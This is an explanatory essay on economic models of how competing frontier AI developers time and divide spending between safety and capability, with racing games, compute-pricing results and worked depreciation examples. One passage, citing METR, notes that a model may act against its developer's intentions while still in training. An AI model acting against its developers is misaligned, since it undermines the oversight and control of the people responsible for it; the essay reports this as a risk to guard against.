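# When AI developers pay for safety: the timing of safety and capability investment under competition

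## What it means to put capability first and safety later

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has limited money, skilled staff and compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. It uses some of these resources to make its models more capable (capability investment), some to make them less likely to cause harm (safety investment), and some to serve customers. These uses compete, since a chip that is training a stronger model cannot run a safety experiment at the same time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) starts from a split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. These shares are assumptions for a scenario, not figures from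 a company's accounts.

Many people suspect that competition makes developers spend on capability first and leave safety for later. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study of tests for dangerous abilities, gives a version of this view in which developers with rivals lose a lot by delaying their plans, so they leave little time for safety tests and quickly reduce their investment in new ones. This is plausible, but "later" can refer to several different decisions, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

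### Three choices about timing

The narrowest choice is the order of work on a single model. A developer trains, tests and releases a model, and these activities can overlap. OpenAI describes its sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, it trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Its employees then use the model for practical work before people outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage.

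The order matters because a model can do harm before its launch. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes how. Thieves can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees can misuse the model, and it may also act against its developer's intentions while still in training. Testing in the last weeks before release does little to prevent any of this. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them.

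OpenAI's own rules tie the order of work to the level of danger. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needs safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them already during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. In September 2026 the company went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and proposed that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.)

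Across successive models, a developer can fund safety steadily, or it can favour capability for several generations and turn to safety afterwards. Public pledges tend to leave this timing open. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, which means making them behave as intended. The pledge set a total and a final date, so a developer could keep such a promise by using nearly all of the compute in the fourth year.

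When a developer's total compute is growing, its safety investment can look late even if its priorities never change. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. Over five half-year periods, the developer uses more than half of all its safety compute (16 parts in 31) in the last one. The share is the better guide to what the developer chose, while the amount is the better guide to how much safety work existed on a given date.

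The release date is another separate decision. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that "pacing the frontier" means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, with no fixed length of delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that view, the release date alone is uninformative, because a delay does not by itself change how a developer spends its money. The developer may spend the extra months on safety, or it may continue capability research privately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), allows for this second possibility in a version of its model where rivals see a firm's internal capability only after a lag.

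A pause in training affects capability more directly than a late launch does. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. Readers still cannot tell from the length of the pause how OpenAI divides its budget over the years.

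A company might fund safety research generously from the start but test every model at the last minute, while another might test early and often on a tiny budget. Any claim that developers "put safety later" therefore needs to specify which decision it concerns.

### Safety research and safety testing

Developers can do some kinds of safety work earlier than others. Safety research produces knowledge, such as a better training method or a way to detect deception, and much of it carries over to later models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) represents this mathematically by letting safety knowledge accumulate, so that research done in the first year still reduces the danger at every later level of capability. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the reference rate lowers the danger at each later level to about 36% of what it would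 otherwise be. Gan fitted that figure to a scenario and did not measure it from real research.

Safety testing means checking a particular model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers can write the questions and build the equipment beforehand, but they cannot learn what a model does until some version of it exists. Some testing therefore has to come late, and testing a model after training is not proof that its developer neglected safety.

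Only some safety work happens late in development. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to snapshots of the model from different stages of training over several months, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company rules, found plans for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. METR has also urged developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company.

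Monitoring fits neither description well. A developer can invent a monitoring method early and reuse it, but the method uses compute whenever a model runs, no matter how much the developer spent earlier. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitors.

Other safety work can come much earlier than it usually does. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) sorts a list of safety commitments by stage of a model's life and finds most of them in the second half. Its examples of work that could come sooner include careful selection of training data, written safety requirements like those engineers use in other dangerous industries, and basic research into safer systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a similar argument based on practice in those industries. Aircraft engineers test what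 a bird strike does to a propeller, but that test is one step in a safety argument that must also cover earlier design decisions.

A developer counts as deferring safety work only if it could have done the work earlier and chose to wait. Testing the finished model in the last week before release counts as deferral if the test would have worked just as well on a snapshot from three months earlier, but not if nobody could have run it sooner. Leaving a research programme unfunded for two years also counts if the developer had the staff and the ideas for it.

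Some safety research may get easier once stronger models exist, either because researchers need to study those models or because the models help with the work. Gan's equations include this possibility by letting the yield of safety research depend on capability. Even a developer with no rivals might therefore have good reason to postpone that research. Competition is to blame for postponement only to the extent that rivals postpone more than a single developer would in the same position.

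### Two developers over five periods

In a simple example, two developers of equal size, A and B, compete over five half-year periods. In each period, each developer completes one model and divides 10 units of resources between capability and safety research. Neither can save units for later. The example leaves out customers and testing costs, so that all safety spending goes to work that could be done early. At the end of the fifth period, the developers compete for a leading place in the market, worth 100, which the one with more capability is more likely to win. A disaster at any time before then puts both out of business.

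Spending in one period is a *flow*, and the still-useful result of past spending is a *stock*. Two developers can spend the same totals on capability and safety but have very different stocks along the way. The table compares two ways of spending 40 units on capability and 10 on safety, assuming that nothing loses its value.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
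| Steady plan: capability / safety spending | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| Steady plan: capability / safety stock | 8 / 2 | 16 / 4 | 24 / 6 | 32 / 8 | 40 / 10 |
| Capability-first plan: capability / safety spending | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 4 / 6 |
| Capability-first plan: capability / safety stock | 10 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 29 / 1 | 36 / 4 | 40 / 10 |

Both plans reach the same totals after five periods. After period three, however, the capability-first developer has 29 units of capability and 1 of safety, against 24 and 6 under the steady plan. Economists use the term *front-loading* for spending more of a given budget early than late. The capability-first plan front-loads capability and defers safety, which the five-period totals don't show.

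*Depreciation* is the loss of a stock's usefulness over time. If the depreciation rate is 20 percent a period, 10 units of capability from period one shrink to 8 in period two, 6.4 in period three and about 4.1 in period five. Each period's stock equals the previous period's stock times one minus the depreciation rate, plus new spending. Capability and safety can depreciate at different rates, and so can chips and data.

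*Discounting* expresses how much less a later payoff is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the prize of 100 in period five is worth about 66 in period one. Gan assumes a higher factor of about 0.985 per half-year, based on a rate of 0.25 percent a month, so waiting one period by itself lowers a payoff's value by only about 1.5 percent. The possibility of disaster further reduces the value of later payoffs, because a developer collects them only if it survives until then.

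Economists describe that possibility with a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. In the five-period example, a hazard of 2 percent a period would add up to just under 10 percent by the end. The hazard can also vary. In Gan's model, it rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, and it is zero while capability is at or below that threshold.

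An *externality* is an effect on other people that the decision-maker does not take into account. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of the prize, so that each firm's prospects are worth 50. A can speed up, but doing so adds two percentage points to the chance of disaster, which lowers each firm's expected winnings by 1. A weighs its gain from speed against its own loss of 1, although the two firms together lose 2. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Neither firm counts harm to the public, which METR stresses and which could be far larger. Externalities can also be good. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), many firms build products on one provider's model, and the provider's safety spending makes all of them safer.

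The last concept is *equilibrium* (in full, Nash equilibrium), a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. A pair of plans is an equilibrium if A could not do better with any other plan while B's stays fixed, and the same holds for B. An equilibrium may leave both developers worse off than some other pair of plans would, and a game can have more than one equilibrium.

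A developer's options depend on what it can see of its rivals. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer decides once, at the same time as its rivals, how much compute to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In the example, A would fix all five splits at the start under the first model, and look at B's progress before each new split under the second. Promises, threats and secrecy can matter only in the second case.

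### The questions

To tell whether competing developers put off safety work they could have done sooner, we need to compare them with what one developer would do alone, because some waiting may be sensible even without competition.

A model with a single date can show a developer spending too little on safety, but not spending too late. To show late spending, the model must include stocks of capability and safety that build up over time, because the case for investing early in either one rests on the effects that early investment still has in later periods.

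Many of the models omit depreciation. In Gan's model, safety knowledge only grows, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that pauses keeps all the capability it had. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) treats AI capacity as a stock that can drop by a fifth in a single loss and then recover through saving, but leaves gradual depreciation for later work. In practice, chips age, and a safety test can stop being informative about newer models. If capability and safety knowledge depreciate at different rates, the best time to invest in each may change.

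## How rivals divide resources between safety and capability at a single date

In the simplest economic models of AI competition, each developer chooses its level of safety once, at the same time as its rivals and without seeing their choices. Chance then determines who wins and whether there is a disaster. Nothing builds up over time. Models that follow developers over time reuse most of the same parts.

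### A game with two choices

Mckay Jensen, who co-wrote *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, gives a very small example in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance. Two developers each choose a safe or a risky course. A safe developer earns 1 and a risky one earns 3, but the risky course also creates a 1-in-2 chance of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. The table shows expected payoffs, with developer A's first.

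| | B plays safe | B takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| A takes the risk | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If only A takes the risk, it has an even chance of earning 3, or 1.5 on average, while B has an even chance of earning 1. If both take it, each earns 3 only when neither causes a disaster. The two risks are independent, so that happens a quarter of the time, and each developer earns 0.75 on average.

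A earns more by taking the risk whether B plays safe (1.5 rather than 1) or also takes the risk (0.75 rather than 0.5). The same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both take the risk and earn 0.75, although both would earn 1 by playing safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Safety here is a *public good* because both developers benefit equally from it no matter who provides it, so each would rather the other provide it.

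The two developers are not competing for anything. A's gain takes nothing away from B, and all the harm comes through the disaster they share. A developer with no rival would also take the risk, since 1.5 is more than 1. Together, the two developers earn 2 if both play safe or only one takes the risk, but 1.5 if both take it, so a company that owned both would never allow that. Showing what rivalry adds would require a model with a prize that only one developer can win.

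### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how rival developers trade safety against capability at a single date, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model. Each developer has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system avoids disaster. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

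In the model, a number called enmity, e, represents how bad a developer considers losing, from hardly bad at all to almost as bad as a disaster. If e is 0.4, a developer regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The winner's payoff is its own safety level, s, and a loser's payoff is (1 − e) times the winner's safety level.

Suppose all developers know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can still win if it accepts a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level and e is the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity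 of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could be perfectly safe and still win.

Extra competitors raise the risk of disaster because they narrow the lead. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, the average gap between the top two of n developers is μ/(n + 1). With μ at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 80 percent with two developers and 90 percent with five. The useful result is the direction of the effect. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or μ. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the risk can rise when developers learn where they stand in the race.

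Bova and colleagues used the model to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous future profits. The pledge reduces the difference between winning and losing, which works like a reduction in enmity, so the leader can choose more safety.

In this model of the race, each developer's capability is taken as given. A developer chooses how careful to be, but it can't shift money from safety to capability.

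### Buying safety and capability with the same compute

Jensen and colleagues make both of them purchases. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it into an amount Xp for capability and an amount Xs for safety. Two equations give the results, where p is capability and s is safety:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β determine how quickly results grow with compute. At 0.5, for example, four times as much compute gives twice the result. The last exponent, θ, measures the trade-off between safety and capability. Capability has no effect on safety if θ is 0, while at 1, doubling capability halves safety unless the developer devotes more compute to safety. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are easier to make safe.

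In this model, a developer's safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent probability. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers with s = 4 have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of avoiding one. Jensen and colleagues also study a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total capability. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster and the losers receive 0. If there is a disaster, every developer pays a cost d. A developer therefore tries to maximise

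σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (Xs + Xp)

where σ is the probability of no disaster and q is the developer's chance of winning. Compute spent on safety raises σ, which helps every developer. Compute spent on capability raises q, but only by lowering the rivals' chances, and it makes the developer's own system less safe if θ is positive.

In a simpler version of the model in Jensen's series, where θ is 0, capability rises but safety doesn't change when both developers become more productive at capability. Their chances of winning stay the same, so both could move some compute to safety. Neither does, because its rival would benefit equally from the extra safety and could also pull ahead in capability.

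Jensen and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the price of compute changes. One might expect dearer compute to slow the race and make everyone safer. They find that, for identical developers, a higher price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Putting the first equation into the second shows why:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The table shows this for two developers that each start with odds of 4, with α = β = 0.5, so the dividing line α/β is 1.

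| θ | Safety odds multiplied by | Chance that one developer causes no disaster | Chance that neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | | 80% | 64% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 85% | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 74% | 55% |

A price increase works in the opposite direction, since developers then buy less of both. With θ at 2, they lose some safety compute but their systems are also less capable, and the second effect is larger, so the risk falls. With θ at 0, all that a compute tax does for safety is make it more expensive. (Developers need not cut both purchases by the same proportion, so the doubling gives the direction of the change and not its size.)

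Jensen and colleagues found this result numerically and did not prove it. They could not solve the model with a formula, so they wrote a program that repeatedly works out each developer's best response to the others until the choices stop changing. They checked each claim at a finite number of parameter values, so an exception could exist between the points they tried. They call the claims robust observations about how the model behaves, which seems right.

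The larger uncertainty is about θ itself. Many experiments support the assumption that capability grows with compute in roughly this way, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with it. They cite work in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That is encouraging, but it concerns the ordinary behaviour of chatbots in 2022 and doesn't measure how much harder a disaster becomes to prevent as systems improve. Without a value for θ, a government can't use the model to decide whether to tax compute or subsidise it.

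Prices can also differ between developers, for instance if a cloud company gives one of them a discount. A large enough discount for a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. A small discount can instead make disaster more likely. Giving the discount to the developer that fears disaster most can also increase the risk, because its less worried rival cuts safety to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues computed, it was safer to give the discount to the less worried developer, which then felt less pressure to race.

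This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a big lead lets the leader be careful. But the model of Jensen and colleagues probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prize has a fixed size. Capability affects who wins the prize but not its value, so a developer with no rivals would win at any level of capability and have no reason to invest in more. Real developers can earn more from a better AI system even without rivals. Jensen and colleagues accept that their result about large discounts would not strictly hold in that case.

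### More rivals and richer rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when the number of developers changes or when each has more to spend. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

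Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, which leaves less for safety across the industry.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, since the firms have enough to invest in both safety and capability. Past a critical number of firms, extra resources make it less safe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that governments might therefore do best to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. This differs from a general tax on compute, though Jensen and colleagues would also allow for cases where cheaper compute helps.

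Below that same critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In an invented example, a firm's rivals will race in any case and create a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which the firm would lose 100. If the firm stays out, its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32 percent, but it also gets a 20 percent chance of winning 50, so its expected loss is 22. It therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

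Bueno de Mesquita concludes that an AI company in this position might sincerely call for industry-wide regulation while racing as hard as it can, since the rules would bind its rivals too. The argument shows only that such calls can be consistent with self-interest, not whether any particular company means them.

*The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and it derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

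Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by committing to a slower, safer course, if its rivals believe the commitment. The rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. But rivals are hard to convince. In the two-by-two game above, a promise to play safe would not be credible, because each developer does better by taking the risk even when the other plays safe.

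More competitors do not always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the AGI paper, which Polborn also co-wrote. In this earlier model, developers choose how much to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a developer's technology stronger and more likely to win, but a catastrophe happens if the least restricted system passes an unknown danger point.

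A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, because the rival's system determines the danger. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches the rival. All developers end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the developer that values winning most.

When there are more developers, each gains less from being slightly more reckless. In Polborn's formula, the gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, so it falls from 0.25 with two to 0.16 with five. But each developer also has a smaller expected prize to protect, and so less reason to be careful. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. More exactly, his formula implies that the pressure to loosen restrictions is stronger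 with two developers than with three only if the most reckless developer values the prize at less than that loss. If that developer values the prize at more than the loss, adding a third developer increases the pressure.

The two papers differ on whether restraint uses resources. In Polborn's earlier model it uses none, and a newcomer adds danger only if it is less careful than everyone else. In the AGI paper, speed and safety draw on the same limited budget. That assumption fits compute better, because capability and safety work compete for the same chips. It also fits the question of how developers divide their spending, so the paper's finding that fragmentation shifts resources towards speed deserves more weight here.

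### What developers do when safety gets cheaper

A breakthrough that makes safety cheaper may reduce risk by less than one would hope, because developers may respond by advancing capability faster, much as drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and it matters more when moving faster also helps to beat a rival. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), built with the research group Modeling Cooperation, lets users explore the effect in an interactive model.

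Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts a 10 percent risk of disaster to reach a certain level of capability, and a new training method halves that risk to 5 percent. The developer could keep its capability the same and be safer, or it could build something more capable at a risk of 8 percent. It and its rivals would all be tempted to build the more capable system. If they did, they would give up part of the safety improvement for more capability. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit.

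Developers can't always respond this way. A developer may have reached what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more capability is prohibitively expensive. It then can't use the savings from cheaper safety to gain capability, so the risk falls. Oddly, this means a modest breakthrough may help most when used by developers that ignore safety, because they are the most likely to be at the boundary. Developers that have limited their capability for safety's sake still have room to increase it, so only a large breakthrough is sure to make them safer.

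Total risk can rise after a safety breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely because it requires an improvement that works at every level of capability and a particular rule for who wins. It is more plausible that developers respond by adding capability, which offsets only part of the safety gain. In Jensen's simpler model, too, both safety and capability rise when safety work becomes more productive. This is not a reason to give up on safety research, but estimates of a breakthrough's benefit should account for how developers respond to it.

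### When accidents cost the seller money

In all of these models, safety slows a developer down or uses up resources that could have gone to winning, and customers don't pay extra for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, instead considers customers who have a reason to pay for safety. They are competing firms that build products on one provider's AI model and are harmed when it goes wrong. Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation, and the agency can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

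Competition gives firms a reason to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Fewer accidents mean lower costs per sale, so a safer firm can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. The size of the effect depends on the number of firms and how similar their products are. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve whenever safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53 percent more safety data than the industry optimum.

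However, under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five reduces the safety data each firm aims for by about 17 percent, because each firm sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs. Competing firms invest more than they would if they coordinated, but each may invest less as the number of competitors grows, so people who argue about whether "competition" helps safety can easily be making different comparisons.

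Frontier developers resemble the provider in this model more than the travel agencies. The provider recovers only part of what its safety spending is worth to the firms through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little. Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it can't show what happens when several frontier developers compete for the same customers.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Jensen and colleagues can represent a similar market with a low or negative θ. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. Competition probably encourages developers to prevent failures that customers notice and blame them for. The market gives developers much weaker reasons to prevent a disaster that would ruin them all at once, because it would give none of them an advantage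 over the others.

### What a single date leaves out

None of this shows that developers buy capability first and safety later. In the five-period example from the previous section, a steady developer and a capability-first developer both end up spending 40 units on capability and 10 on safety. With those totals, the equations of Jensen and colleagues give both developers the same capability and the same chance of disaster.

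The steady developer and the capability-first developer face different risks before the end. If α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, productivity values of A = 8 and B = 1 give each developer an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster at the end. After period three, the steady developer has spent 24 on capability and 6 on safety, and its chance is also 80 percent. The capability-first developer has spent 29 on capability and 1 on safety, and its chance is only about 60 percent. A model with one date has no period three, so the capability-first developer's late safety spending counts as if it had protected the developer all along.

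A few models include timing, but for a different decision. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI. It finds that competition can make firms launch too early if being first is a large advantage, or too late if each would rather learn from a rival's experience.

Jensen and colleagues suggest extending their model to several periods to represent technology building up through investment. Other economists have since modelled rivals that respond to each other over time, as Fudenberg and Koh do, and developers that change the share they spend on safety as they go. To predict the order of spending, any such model must also specify how a developer's existing capability affects the value of buying more.

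## How past capability spending changes the value of spending more

When investment builds up over time, a developer starts each period with the capability that remains from its earlier spending. The effect on its next investment depends mostly on how long capability lasts and on whether existing capability makes further capability cheaper or more expensive.

### Sunk costs, stocks and contracts

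Suppose a developer has spent 8 on a new model and needs to spend 3 more to finish it. If the model will earn 5, the developer should finish it, since 5 is more than 3. The 8 is a *sunk cost*, money that no later choice can recover, so it shouldn't affect the decision. If a different project also costs 3 but will earn 6, the developer should switch to it, however much it has already spent on the first model.

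The past spending still matters because of what it produced. The half-finished model is part of the developer's stock of capability, and without it the developer would have to spend 11 rather than 3. Past decisions can also leave the developer with contracts and debts. If it has rented chips for the final stage and owes 2 of the remaining 3 whether or not it uses them, finishing adds only 1 to its bills. It should finish even if the model will earn just 1.5, unless the chips have a better use.

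Anthropic has very large contracts of this kind. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the company told investors in 2026 that it expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over a decade. About 80 percent of that is either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. At least $111.1 billion will go to Google on such terms, but Anthropic can cancel most of its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. For a decision made today, most of the xAI spending is therefore still avoidable, while the Google money is already owed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that one larger estimate, $807 billion, mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

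These contracts make compute cheap to use for safety as well as capability. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use, so chips it must pay for anyway can also run safety experiments. But Anthropic has to earn enough to cover large bills, which gives it a reason to prefer capability that brings in customers soon. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, more than twice what Anthropic was earning at its mid-2026 pace.

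### Two stocks over five periods

A small model shows how ageing affects the order of spending. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study. Capability and safety each have a stock that ages at its own rate:

next stock = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock + new investment

As in the earlier example, there are five half-year periods. The discount factor is 0.95, and a new unit of either stock costs the same in every period. This time, capability earns income in every period, as a model with paying customers does, instead of helping a developer win one prize at the end. Safety matters only in period five, perhaps because the first dangerous model will be ready then.

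A unit of capability bought in period one earns 1 straight away. With 10 percent depreciation, 0.9 of it remains in period two, and discounting reduces the income from that to 0.855. Over all five periods, the unit earns

1 + 0.855 + 0.731 + 0.625 + 0.534 = 3.75

A unit bought in period five has time to earn only 1. If costs are discounted in the same way as income, a given amount of money therefore buys 3.75 times as much value in period one as in period five. At 50 percent depreciation it buys only 1.86 times as much, because only a quarter of a unit bought in period one is left by period three.

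The opposite is true of safety. If the developer needs a unit of safety in period five, buying it in period one makes it 1.23 times as expensive (1/0.95⁴) just because the developer pays four periods sooner. The developer must also buy extra to allow for depreciation. At 10 percent depreciation per period, it needs 1.52 units in period one to have 1 left in period five, and the total cost is 1.87 times as high. At 50 percent, it needs 16 units, and the total cost is 19.6 times as high.

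| Depreciation rate per period | Value of capability bought in period one, relative to period five | Cost of period-five safety bought in period one, relative to period five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.52 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 19.6 |

These comparisons assume that the developer can move money between periods. If it has a fixed budget of 10 units each period and can't save any of it, early safety is even more expensive, because each unit spent on safety in period one could have bought capability that earned income for five periods. At 10 percent depreciation, the developer gives up 1.52 units of early capability worth 3.75 each, or 5.71 in total. If it waits until period five, it gives up one unit of capability that would have earned 1, which is worth 0.81 in period one. Early safety is therefore 7.0 times as expensive (3.75 × 1.87).

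Capability and safety can depreciate at different rates. The next table shows the cost of buying safety in period one as a multiple of its cost in period five, with a fixed budget in each period.

| | Safety loses 0% | Safety loses 10% | Safety loses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability loses 0% | 5.6 | 8.5 | 89 |
| Capability loses 10% | 4.6 | 7.0 | 74 |
| Capability loses 50% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 37 |

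The case for leaving safety until later is weaker when capability depreciates faster and stronger when safety does, but every number in the table is greater than 1. If the developer needs 10 units of safety in period five, its best plan is to spend nothing on safety for four periods and then its whole budget in the fifth. This plan is more extreme than the capability-first plan in the earlier example. Since the developer here has no rivals, a capability-first budget is not by itself a sign of competition.

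The result depends heavily on capability earning income before period five. If capability, like safety, counts only in period five, as it would in a contest for a single prize, the developer should buy the longer-lasting stock first. Suppose capability loses 50 percent a period and safety 10 percent. The developer should then buy safety first and capability last, because the 1.52 units of capability it gives up in period one would have shrunk to about 0.1 by period five, whereas buying the same safety in period five means giving up a full unit. If both stocks depreciate at the same rate, the order makes no difference.

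### Reasons to buy some safety early

The extreme plan also assumes that a developer can buy any amount of safety in one period at a constant price, which is unrealistic for research. A team ten times as large will probably not learn ten times as much in six months, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and trained staff are hard to find at short notice.

One way to represent this is to let the safety produced in each period equal the square root of that period's spending, so that four times the money produces twice the safety. Jensen and colleagues use a square root in one of their worked cases, though for a single purchase of compute. With this change, the cheapest plan includes some safety spending in every period. If the developer can move money between periods, it spends 0.66 times as much in period one as in period five when safety doesn't depreciate, 0.29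 times as much at 10 percent depreciation and 0.003 times as much at 50 percent. At 10 percent, it would split a safety budget of 10 units into roughly 1.0, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.4 over the five periods.

This works only if the square root applies to each period's spending. If it applies to the accumulated stock instead, concentrating work in one period carries no penalty, and the developer should again wait until the end. Fixed budgets also delay safety spending, even when the square root applies to each period. When both stocks lose 10 percent, the developer spends only 2 percent as much on safety in period one as in period five, because early safety spending still reduces its capability so much.

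Another reason to invest in safety early is that a disaster may be possible in every period. If the danger is the same in each period and a unit of safety always reduces it by the same amount, safety bought in period one protects all five periods, while safety bought in period five protects only the last. With 10 percent depreciation, the early unit is worth 3.75 times as much as the late one, the same ratio as for capability. With 50 percent depreciation, it is worth 1.86 times as much. Under these conditions, the timing of the benefits is no longer a reason to put capability before safety.

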